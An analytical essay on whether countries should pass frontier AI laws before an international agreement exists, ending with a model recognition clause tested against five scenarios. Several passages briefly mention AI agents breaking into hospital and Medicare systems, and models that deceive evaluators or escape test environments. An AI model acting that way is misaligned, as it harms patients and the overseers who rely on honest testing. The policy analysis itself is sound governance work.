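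Few people conclude from this that countries should have no frontier law until a treaty exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the premise. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his essay of 30 November 2026, in which he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he still wants legislation now, and he proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

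Others defend waiting, or something like it, on narrower grounds. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a "kill switch" for AI models can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Kevin Frazier argues that frontier models are a matter for the federal government because differing state rules can damage the national economy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that supporters of preemption similarly expect differing state rules to hold back innovation.

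The case for waiting is much stronger for limits on training than for conditions on sale. The EU AI Act covers providers wherever they are established, so a company that moves its data centre to Texas must still comply if it wants European customers. A British order to switch off a model could cut off service to British users, even though it could not delete copies abroad. There is also little evidence that developers have moved to escape rules on frontier AI, and United Nations University's warning about such moves did not name any developer that had moved.

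### Legislating first

A country that legislates early is doing work a treaty would require anyway, because treaties need national laws to carry them out. It also still has its law if no treaty is ever agreed.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency built on national rules that tighten in stages. At first, developers would only have to notify their government of large training runs. Later they would need a risk assessment, and eventually the government's approval. Belfield thinks the whole system may take years or decades to build, so national law would have to work alone until then.

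British politicians have made the same argument more urgently. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment. It recommended domestic legislation together with an international convention. The LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for Britain to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence at home while leading negotiations on a worldwide ban.

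Two bills would ban superintelligence domestically and seek international alignment, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the other in the United States. The British bill defines superintelligence by its ability to cause serious damage to national security by making human authorities ineffective. A regulator would struggle to apply that definition before a model is trained. An international agreement that used a compute threshold would be easier to apply but would cover different models. If the UK passed the bill and later joined such an agreement, it would probably have to amend the bill.

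*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the same reasoning to US states. It says they should keep full authority to legislate "unless and until" Congress enacts and implements a strong federal framework. Requiring implementation would be useful in an international setting too. A country would then keep its own rule until inspections had begun, even if the treaty had already entered into force.

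### The Oxford advice on a British bill

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) considers what a country that legislates first should do with its law once an international scheme exists. The paper followed a meeting of experts at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Most frontier developers are foreign, so a British law that ignored them would achieve little, but Britain would overreach if it tried to supervise every laboratory in California. The group advised the government to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. It wanted an international system in which regulators and evaluators gave each other such assurances, but recognised that no single country could create one.

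For the emergency power, the group proposed a clause applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. American antitrust law already uses a similar test, covering much foreign conduct only if that conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce.

Suppose a company in Singapore, with no office or customers in Britain, runs an agent inside its own business, and the company's tests show that the agent can break into hospital computers. The law would apply before the agent had attacked anyone, because the possible harm is substantial and, after those tests, foreseeable. The law would not cover a company whose chatbot sometimes gives a student in Leeds the wrong date for a battle. Because the law's test depends on effects rather than sales, it would also cover internal agents like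 the one that broke into Australia's Medicare website.

The group thought this wording would limit the clause. It would exclude most small developers, but it would hardly limit Britain's claim over large ones, because almost any frontier model could foreseeably do substantial harm somewhere. The practical limit is enforcement, since Britain could fine a company with staff or bank accounts in London but would need Singapore's help to stop the agent in the example.

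The government never introduced the bill. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but LabourList still complained in December 2025 that no bill had appeared. Andy Burnham's government declined to support Sobel's ban, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

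Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs he wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI a year later. Britain had no statute on frontier AI, so in practice it was waiting for an international agreement, whether or not the government intended to.

Relying on others had meanwhile become harder. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, though Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed its tests by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2024 advice, now asks whether Britain has "reliable, sovereign access" to frontier AI. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely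 on access* adds that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the large computing facilities in Britain. These problems do not refute the advice, which covers only credible assurances, but a government that follows it needs a plan in case a foreign state withdraws the evidence.

### Refusing to defer

Even an honest foreign regulator may accept a risk that another country would not. Suppose one country expects great medical benefits from a model and so would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that it causes a catastrophe, while another would tolerate only 1 in a million. A common limit of 1 in 100,000 would be too strict for the first country and ten times too lax for the second. The two countries disagree about how much risk to allow, and better inspections cannot settle that.

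The Commons committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. It does not reject international rules, but its principle implies that Britain could accept a foreign test result and still decide for itself whether the result was good enough.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, gives a different reason in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that independent regulators produce independent ideas and cover ground that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set a federal floor for risks such as threats to human survival, and let states go further. Amodei also wants any federal bill to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. All three would accept a common standard as long as it doesn't stop anyone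 from doing more.

The United States and China name the same dangers but have very different rules. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says Chinese guidance now lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape their test environments. But China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect how such a company trained its model, though no independent evaluator has a right to follow the training as it happens. Zhao also doubts that releasing a model's weights clearly counts as providing a service. An American regulator that deferred to these rules might therefore miss a model that a Chinese company released for anyone to download.

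### Catching a violation in time

Opponents of reliance argue that a violation may come to light only after it has done its damage. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a hidden training run. Their chance of noticing a three-month run before it ends is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

Belfield thinks inspectors would have an easier job with AI than in the nuclear field. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He warns that the approach would be much less appealing if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing. Scher and colleagues expect such problems to become more likely the longer an agreement is delayed.

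A national regulator could not find the hidden training run either. Canada would learn nothing more about a secret data centre in another country by refusing to rely on the agreement, but it could test a model before allowing its sale in Canada. If that test had a 60% chance of exposing a dangerous model that inspectors had missed, the chance of catching it before sale would rise from 49% to about 80%. The test would not help if the developer used the model only internally or a thief published its weights.

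Nuclear inspections provide the most relevant evidence, and it is mixed. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared in the 1980s, but Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. AI inspectors who check only declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones.

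Outside assurances about a model's safety may also be less independent than they look. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, sees this as a possible conflict of interest. Medical device manufacturers also pay their auditors, but regulators watch those auditors at work.

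### A leading state outside the agreement

The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so if either stayed out, the agreement would not cover many of the models that worry other countries most. Members would also have reason to leave, since they would be limiting themselves while the outsider moved ahead.

American membership looks difficult for now. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, although he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China in November. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so at least eleven Republicans would have to support it. The president would also have to ratify it. A less formal agreement could avoid the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Today's rivalry with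 China doesn't rule out a later agreement, since Wiblin thinks stronger chip export controls could improve America's bargaining position if it ever sought a treaty.

National law is arguably more useful when a leading state stays out of the agreement. A country cannot control how an outsider trains a model, but it can set conditions for selling that model to its own citizens. How much this achieves depends on the size of the market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that Britain's leverage is limited because it has neither the United States' influence over the industry nor the EU's market power. The Oxford group was more hopeful and expected a "London Effect", in which good British rules would shape conduct abroad. A developer might decide that a separate version of its model for Britain was not worth making, so British ministers would do better to set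 conditions jointly with the EU or Japan.

A leading country that joins and then leaves can do more harm than one that never joined, because other countries may have dismantled their own rules in the meantime. The EU's experience with flights suggests a suspended rule is hard to revive. A country can reduce this danger by keeping its regulator, forms and at least some duties in use throughout.

### When a shared standard becomes a ceiling

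An agreement can discourage stricter national rules without forbidding them. Suppose Britain and Japan recognise each other's rules, and both require developers to show that a model gives a novice little help in making a virus. Britain later wants to require models to withhold such help from experts too. Japanese developers could still sell in Britain under Japan's rule, so the new requirement would apply only to British developers. They complain to ministers that it would put them at a disadvantage, and Britain drops the plan.

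The negotiators could avoid this by setting only minimum rules and letting each member apply stricter ones to everyone who sells in its territory. Developers would then lose some of the savings from mutual recognition. Minimum rules would still help, because some countries would otherwise have no rules for frontier AI.

American states offer some evidence, although they copied each other's rules instead of recognising them. New York weakened its law when it aligned it with California's, cutting the maximum penalties by 90%. Illinois started from the same model but went further by adding a yearly audit.

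The ceiling argument hardly applies to recognition of test results. An AI regulator, like a pesticide regulator, could accept foreign test scores and still raise its own pass mark at any time for both domestic and foreign developers.

Companies can also treat a legal standard as the most they need to do. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". If he is right, a foreign regulator that relied on the SB 53 framework might be reading the less important document. For a related reason, Amodei would keep civil liability in place, so that a company could not escape paying for harm merely by showing that it complied with AI legislation.

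### Losing expertise

A regulator that accepts other people's tests for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can tell a good test from a bad one, and may not notice the loss because it still receives certificates. Experts in AI are hard to replace. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector and that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The Commons committee wants Britain to keep its skills at the frontier of AI and constantly refresh them, and reading foreign reports is unlikely to be enough to do that.

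The best reply also starts from the scarcity of testers, who can specialise instead of repeating the same work if they accept each other's results. Small countries with no testers of their own risk even less, because they have no testing skills to lose.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a regulator loses skills it stops using, so the evidence is indirect. EASA had the engineers and pilots to do its own check of the Boeing 737 MAX after the crashes, largely because it also certifies Airbus's aircraft. An AI regulator in a country without frontier developers has no such regular work and would have to create some to keep its skills.

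If a national testing body repeated four foreign evaluations a year, it would spend roughly $2 million, based on The Future Society's 2023 estimate of about €410,000 each. Associated Press puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Four repeat tests would therefore take about 20% of the American budget and 2.5% of the British one. If a serious evaluation now cost five times as much, the British institute could still afford all four, but they would take the American centre's entire budget.

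Some specialists can work outside the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes using an initial British bill to build regulatory capacity, while keeping the AI Security Institute as an independent technical body without regulatory powers. The regulator would then need enough experts of its own to question the AI Security Institute's advice.

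### In force, untested or merely expected

The weight these arguments deserve depends on the stage the agreement has reached. An agreement *in force* with a record has inspectors, past disputes and members that have already faced pressure to cheat or leave. An agreement that is signed but *untested* has a text, members and perhaps an inspectorate, but nobody knows whether the members or inspectors will act against a powerful country. An agreement that is only *expected* may have no text at all.

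| Argument | In force, with a record | Signed but untested | Merely expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits move training abroad | Weak among members, which share the limit | Applies if some members delay | Applies to limits on training, much less to conditions on sale |
| A treaty needs domestic law | Each member must keep its law working | Strong: members must pass laws before inspections can begin | Strong: early laws still work if no treaty comes |
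| Inspectors may miss a violation | Past cases show how serious this is | Strongest: nobody has tried to deceive the inspectors | No inspectors exist, so there is nothing to rely on |
| A leading state may stay out or leave | Membership is known; departure remains possible | Strong: a signatory may never ratify | Strongest: nobody knows who will join |
| Recognition becomes a ceiling | Strongest: companies have built their business around the standard | Moderate: members can still change the text | A legislature may put off stricter rules in the hope of a treaty |
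| Regulators lose expertise | Grows with every year of reliance | Small, unless staff leave early | The regulator may never hire them |

Two of the objections to deference grow stronger if an agreement succeeds. After a decade of it working well, its inspectors will be more trustworthy, but national regulators will have had less practice using their own skills, and any stricter rule would disrupt more businesses.

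Ten years without a reported violation would not show that inspections work, because inspectors might have missed every violation. Members could test the inspectorate by asking a trusted group to hide a small cluster of chips and seeing whether inspectors found it. If they found all ten clusters in ten trials, their detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, because inspectors with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Thirty successes in thirty trials would raise that lower bound to about 90%. A regulator relying on the agreement could ask for such results before giving up a duty, and keep its own rules on conduct that the trials did not cover.

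While an agreement is untested, a regulator could reasonably adopt its forms and definitions, accept test results produced under it as evidence and save developers some paperwork, but should not yet repeal any national rules. If an agreement is only expected, drafters can leave room for it in the statute but have no reason to suspend a safety duty.

The Manchester compact belongs in this last group. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed aims: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. The summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. If leaders sign a compact there and a country that waited for it then takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force, its developers will have no binding duties under that law until late 2029.

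## A model clause tested against five outcomes

A legislature that starts drafting now can't know whether an agreement on frontier training will exist when its law takes effect. The clause below illustrates how the law could allow for several possibilities. It comes from an imaginary law that requires approval of training runs above 10^26 operations, in a country that hosts some frontier developers.

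Lawmakers in Washington have already proposed requiring approval for AI training. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system in which the department could adjust its definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

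### The recognition clause

In this illustration, "the Office" is the national authority that approves training.

1. *Duties from the start.* A developer must obtain the Office's approval before it starts a training run above 10^26 operations in this country, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must also test models before release, report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect staff who report dangers. These duties apply from the day this Act comes into force, even if this country is negotiating or has signed an agreement.
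   - *Reason:* Negotiations may fail or take decades, and the country needs a working rule in the meantime.
2. *Conditions for recognition.* The Office may recognise an agreement if it publishes evidence that (a) the agreement is in force in this country; (b) its inspectors have worked for at least 12 months, can enter a site without the consent of the state they are inspecting, have found hidden chips in realistic trials, and share their results with the Office; and (c) the ten developers with the most capable models are all based in member states.
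   - *Reason:* A limit on training gives little protection if it is not yet law, if nobody can detect a breach, or if leading developers are outside it.
3. *Duty covered.* Recognition replaces only the duty to obtain approval, and only for a run that the agreement's authority has examined and approved. This Act still applies to every other run and every other duty.
   - *Reason:* The agreement may not examine every run that national law covers, and approval of a run says little about what the finished model will do.
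4. *Declaration.* A developer that wants to rely on recognition declares this before the run starts and attaches the international approval. Breaking the terms of that approval then breaches this Act. The developer cannot withdraw its declaration once the run has begun.
   - *Reason:* The Office needs to know which rules govern each run and to be able to punish a breach in its own courts.
5. *Reporting.* The developer sends the Office a copy of everything it sends the agreement's authority about the run, on the same day. It reports incidents directly to the Office, even if it also reports them elsewhere.
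   - *Reason:* Without these records, the Office could neither notice a problem nor take over if the agreement ended.
6. *Safeguard powers.* If the Office has credible evidence of serious harm, it may inspect a developer, demand logs, pause a run, or stop the use or sale of a model, even if the agreement's authority has approved the run. It gives written reasons within 7 days. The developer may appeal to a court, but the order stays in force meanwhile and lapses after 90 days unless the Office renews it.
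   - *Reason:* A danger may appear only after approval, and the Office may have to act before an international body can meet.
7. *Review, suspension and return.* The Office reviews recognition every year, and immediately if a member gives notice of withdrawal, stops taking part or refuses an inspection. It may suspend recognition for new runs during the review. Recognition ends without a vote on the day a condition in part 2 stops being true. New runs then need the Office's approval, and a developer with a run under way must apply within 30 days.
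   - *Reason:* Legislators may be out of session, or unwilling to reopen an old dispute, when the agreement fails.

The declaration in part 4 follows California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, while part 5 adds the copy that California does not require.

Condition (c) in part 2 ranks developers by capability because a ranking by training compute might leave out China. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 125 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. Newer Chinese models may have used more compute than R1, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that.

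Condition (b) mentions consent because of how the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues handles inspections of suspected sites. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. But the council could call for one only by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. The inspectors would also need the inspected country's approval, and the country would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The agreement's technical body would give everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a smaller member would probably have to negotiate for the same access.

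### The suspension clause

The alternative is much shorter:

> On the day this country signs an international agreement on frontier training, the duties in this Act cease to apply. Parliament may restore them by a vote.

A government might prefer this clause because it would show good faith to other negotiators and immediately spare developers a second approval. The table shows who would be bound by what under each clause.

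| Outcome | Recognition clause | Suspension clause |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement arrives | Developers need national approval above 10^26 operations and owe all other national duties | The same |
| An agreement is signed but not verified | Developers owe the same national duties | Developers owe no duties under the Act; the agreement at most binds governments |
| An agreement is in force and requires approval above 10^27 | Developers need national approval between 10^26 and 10^27, and the agreement's approval above that; they owe all other national duties | Developers need the agreement's approval above 10^27 and no approval below it |
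| A leading party withdraws | Developers need national approval for new runs from the day the withdrawal takes effect | Developers are bound by whatever remains of the agreement until parliament votes |
| A developer in good standing has a serious incident | It must report within 72 hours, hand over logs and obey the Office's orders | It is bound by general criminal and civil law, and must report only if the agreement or another law requires it |

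### No agreement, or one without inspectors

If no agreement is reached, the two clauses have the same legal effect. But a government that expected to sign an agreement soon would have little reason to hire staff under the suspension clause.

The Office's workload would depend on how many models developers trained in the country. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations worldwide by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That implies nearly 60 new models a year, so a country that hosted a tenth of them would receive about six applications a year. The projection is uncertain. Epoch's other scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models by 2027, and CSIS counted only three in May 2026.

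The day after the government signed an agreement, a developer could start training under the suspension clause. Under the recognition clause, it would still need the Office's approval, because no inspectors would yet have a track record to judge.

This period could last a long time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force thirty years later. A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must generally avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but this obligation does not apply to companies.

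Even a modest voluntary scheme takes time to set up. In September 2026, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI safety accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. They would also "aim" to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is not an international agreement. However, a law that suspended companies' duties when they signed it would have done so about three months before the deadline for hiring auditors.

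A government could also trigger the suspension clause by accident. If Canada had had such a clause when it signed the non-binding Paris declaration, a developer could have argued that the declaration was an "agreement on frontier training", because it covers shutting models down during training. A court would probably have disagreed, but the developer might have trained a model before the court ruled.

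Suspending the law at signature would also make the treaty harder to carry out. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that can police banned research and impose penalties. A country that had closed its Office on signing would have to rebuild it, or find another agency, before it could comply.

### An agreement with a threshold of 10^27

Suppose an agreement enters into force, meets all the conditions and requires its own authority to approve runs above 10^27 operations. Under the recognition clause, a developer planning a run the size of Grok 4's would still have to apply to the Office, because the run is below that threshold. For a run of 2 × 10^27 operations, the developer could attach the approval from the agreement's authority instead of seeking the Office's. Under the suspension clause, nobody would examine the smaller run.

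If the agreement banned runs above 10^27 instead of approving them, recognition would save developers nothing, because they would have no international approvals to rely on.

Congress dealt with such differences when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to protect the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol also protects. Under the text published by GovInfo, the American rules supplement the protocol, and "the more stringent provision shall govern" if the two conflict. That works well for quantities of a chemical, where a lower limit is clearly stricter. It is harder to say whether a slow international approval is stricter than a quick national one with more safety tests. Part 3 avoids this comparison because it depends only on whether the agreement's authority examined the run.

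The number of runs between the two thresholds would change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^27 operations in about 17 months. The agreement would then cover the leading developers, and national approval would mainly cover those behind them.

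### A leading party withdraws

The Office would keep its skill at reviewing applications if it still approved runs between 10^26 and 10^27. A stricter agreement would leave it with less to do. Under a ban on all runs above 10^24, it would receive no lawful applications, and a finance ministry might reasonably question why it still needed staff. Suppose the Office had closed its approval section, and a leading member then announced that it was leaving the agreement.

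The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- *Notice.* The member gives four months' notice, the period Finke recommends. When it leaves, the other members stop observing the limit too.
- *Restart.* The government starts rebuilding the approval section on the day of the notice and needs nine months. Nobody has measured this.
- *Growth.* Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

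The evidence on the restart time is limited and mixed. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would give the US Energy Department 90 days to set up an AI evaluation programme, according to Congress Docket. But that deadline shows only how quickly the bill's sponsors want the work done, and the department already runs laboratories with relevant experts. The EU's AI Office, created in early 2024, had not carried out a technical evaluation by March 2025.

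The country would be without a working approval office for

9 − 4 = 5 months

and in that time training compute would grow by a factor of

5^(5/12) ≈ 1.96

The largest runs would therefore roughly double in size before the Office could examine one. At the four- to sixfold yearly growth that Epoch AI gives, they would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1.

It could also be quite different. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that compute growth could slow after 2027 once developers reach that limit. But it also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same results to about a third each year. Over five months, that would make a given amount of computing about 1.6 times as effective, so the combined increase from more computing and better algorithms would be about threefold.

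The fivefold trend also describes growth without a cap. If a cap had held the size of training runs steady for two years while companies kept adding chips, the first runs after it ended could be far more than twice as large, and up to 25 (5²) times as large if everything else had continued on trend.

Five months is also enough time to finish a training run. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days, leaving eight weeks to release the model before the Office reopened. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it worked on one run at the same rate per chip, it would reach 10^27 operations in about 19 days.

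The two clauses give developers opposite legal positions during the gap. Under the recognition clause, they would need approval from the first day, but nobody could grant it, so a new training run above 10^26 would be unlawful for five months. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would deliberately create a similar pause until its new regulator was operating. A government that created one by accident would face strong pressure to waive the rule, especially if companies in the departing country had already started training.

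Under the suspension clause, the same run would be lawful until parliament voted. If the vote took six months and the government began rebuilding only afterwards, the gap would be 6 + 9 − 4 = 11 months, during which training compute would grow about 4.4-fold. After its experience with flights, the EU could hardly assume that such a vote would succeed.

A small standing staff would remove the five-month gap. If it cut the restart to three months, the Office would be ready a month before the notice ended. The advantage depends on the notice period, which varies widely among the treaties Finke compares.

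| Notice | Example | Gap with a nine-month restart | Growth in training compute | Gap with a three-month restart | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Russia's suspension of New START | 9 months | 3.3-fold | 3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | New START's withdrawal clause | 6 months | 2.2-fold | None | None |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal for AI | 5 months | 2.0-fold | None | None |
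| 6 months | START | 3 months | 1.5-fold | None | None |
| 12 months | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | None | None | None | None |

The first row is the most worrying. Russia alleged American violations of New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, and suspended its participation before the treaty expired. It did not formally withdraw. Part 7 therefore requires a review when a member stops taking part, with or without notice. Even a standing staff would leave a three-month gap in that case.

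How quickly the government decides also matters. If ministers spent two months deciding whether the withdrawal was serious, the five-month gap would become seven, while the Office with a standing staff would be only a month late.

Twelve people at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year. They could read the copies that developers send under part 5, process a few practice applications, and keep a list of outside experts willing to join at short notice. A sentence added to part 7 would protect their jobs: "The Office keeps enough staff to resume approvals within three months, and demonstrates this in a public exercise each year."

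Even the fastest restart would not give the Office control over training in the country that left. For models trained there, the Office would have to rely on the test before release and the powers in part 6. The recognition clause keeps these in force throughout, while the suspension clause would have suspended them years earlier.

### A compliant developer has a serious incident

Suppose the agreement's authority approves a run and the developer follows every condition. Months later, an agent that the developer uses internally breaks into a hospital's computers and cancels operations, harming several patients.

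Under the recognition clause, the developer must report this within 72 hours. The Office can order it to disconnect its agents from the internet and hand over the logs. The approval remains valid, and the developer has broken no rule on training. Other developers can still rely on the agreement, because one incident does not show that a condition for recognition has failed. But the Office should ask whether the agreement's authority missed a warning sign in the application.

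Such an order would not normally conflict with the agreement, because a limit on training requires governments to prevent runs above it but doesn't oblige them to allow every smaller run. If the negotiators did promise that approved runs could proceed, they would need to include an exception for emergencies.

Under the suspension clause, the police could investigate and the patients could sue. But the Office could not order the agents offline, and might first hear of the incident from the hospital. If the agreement limited only training compute, the agreement's authority would correctly regard the developer as compliant.

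A drafter could give the emergency power to a court instead. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft, first reported by Politico, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. No other agency could suspend one. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The hospital case might not meet that threshold, even if the agent still had access.

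Developers have good reason to want a judge involved. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The recognition clause lets the Office act first and a court review the order afterwards. This allows a quick response to an attack still in progress, but a mistaken order could stay in place for up to 90 days. The drafter could reduce that risk by requiring the court to hear an appeal within two weeks.
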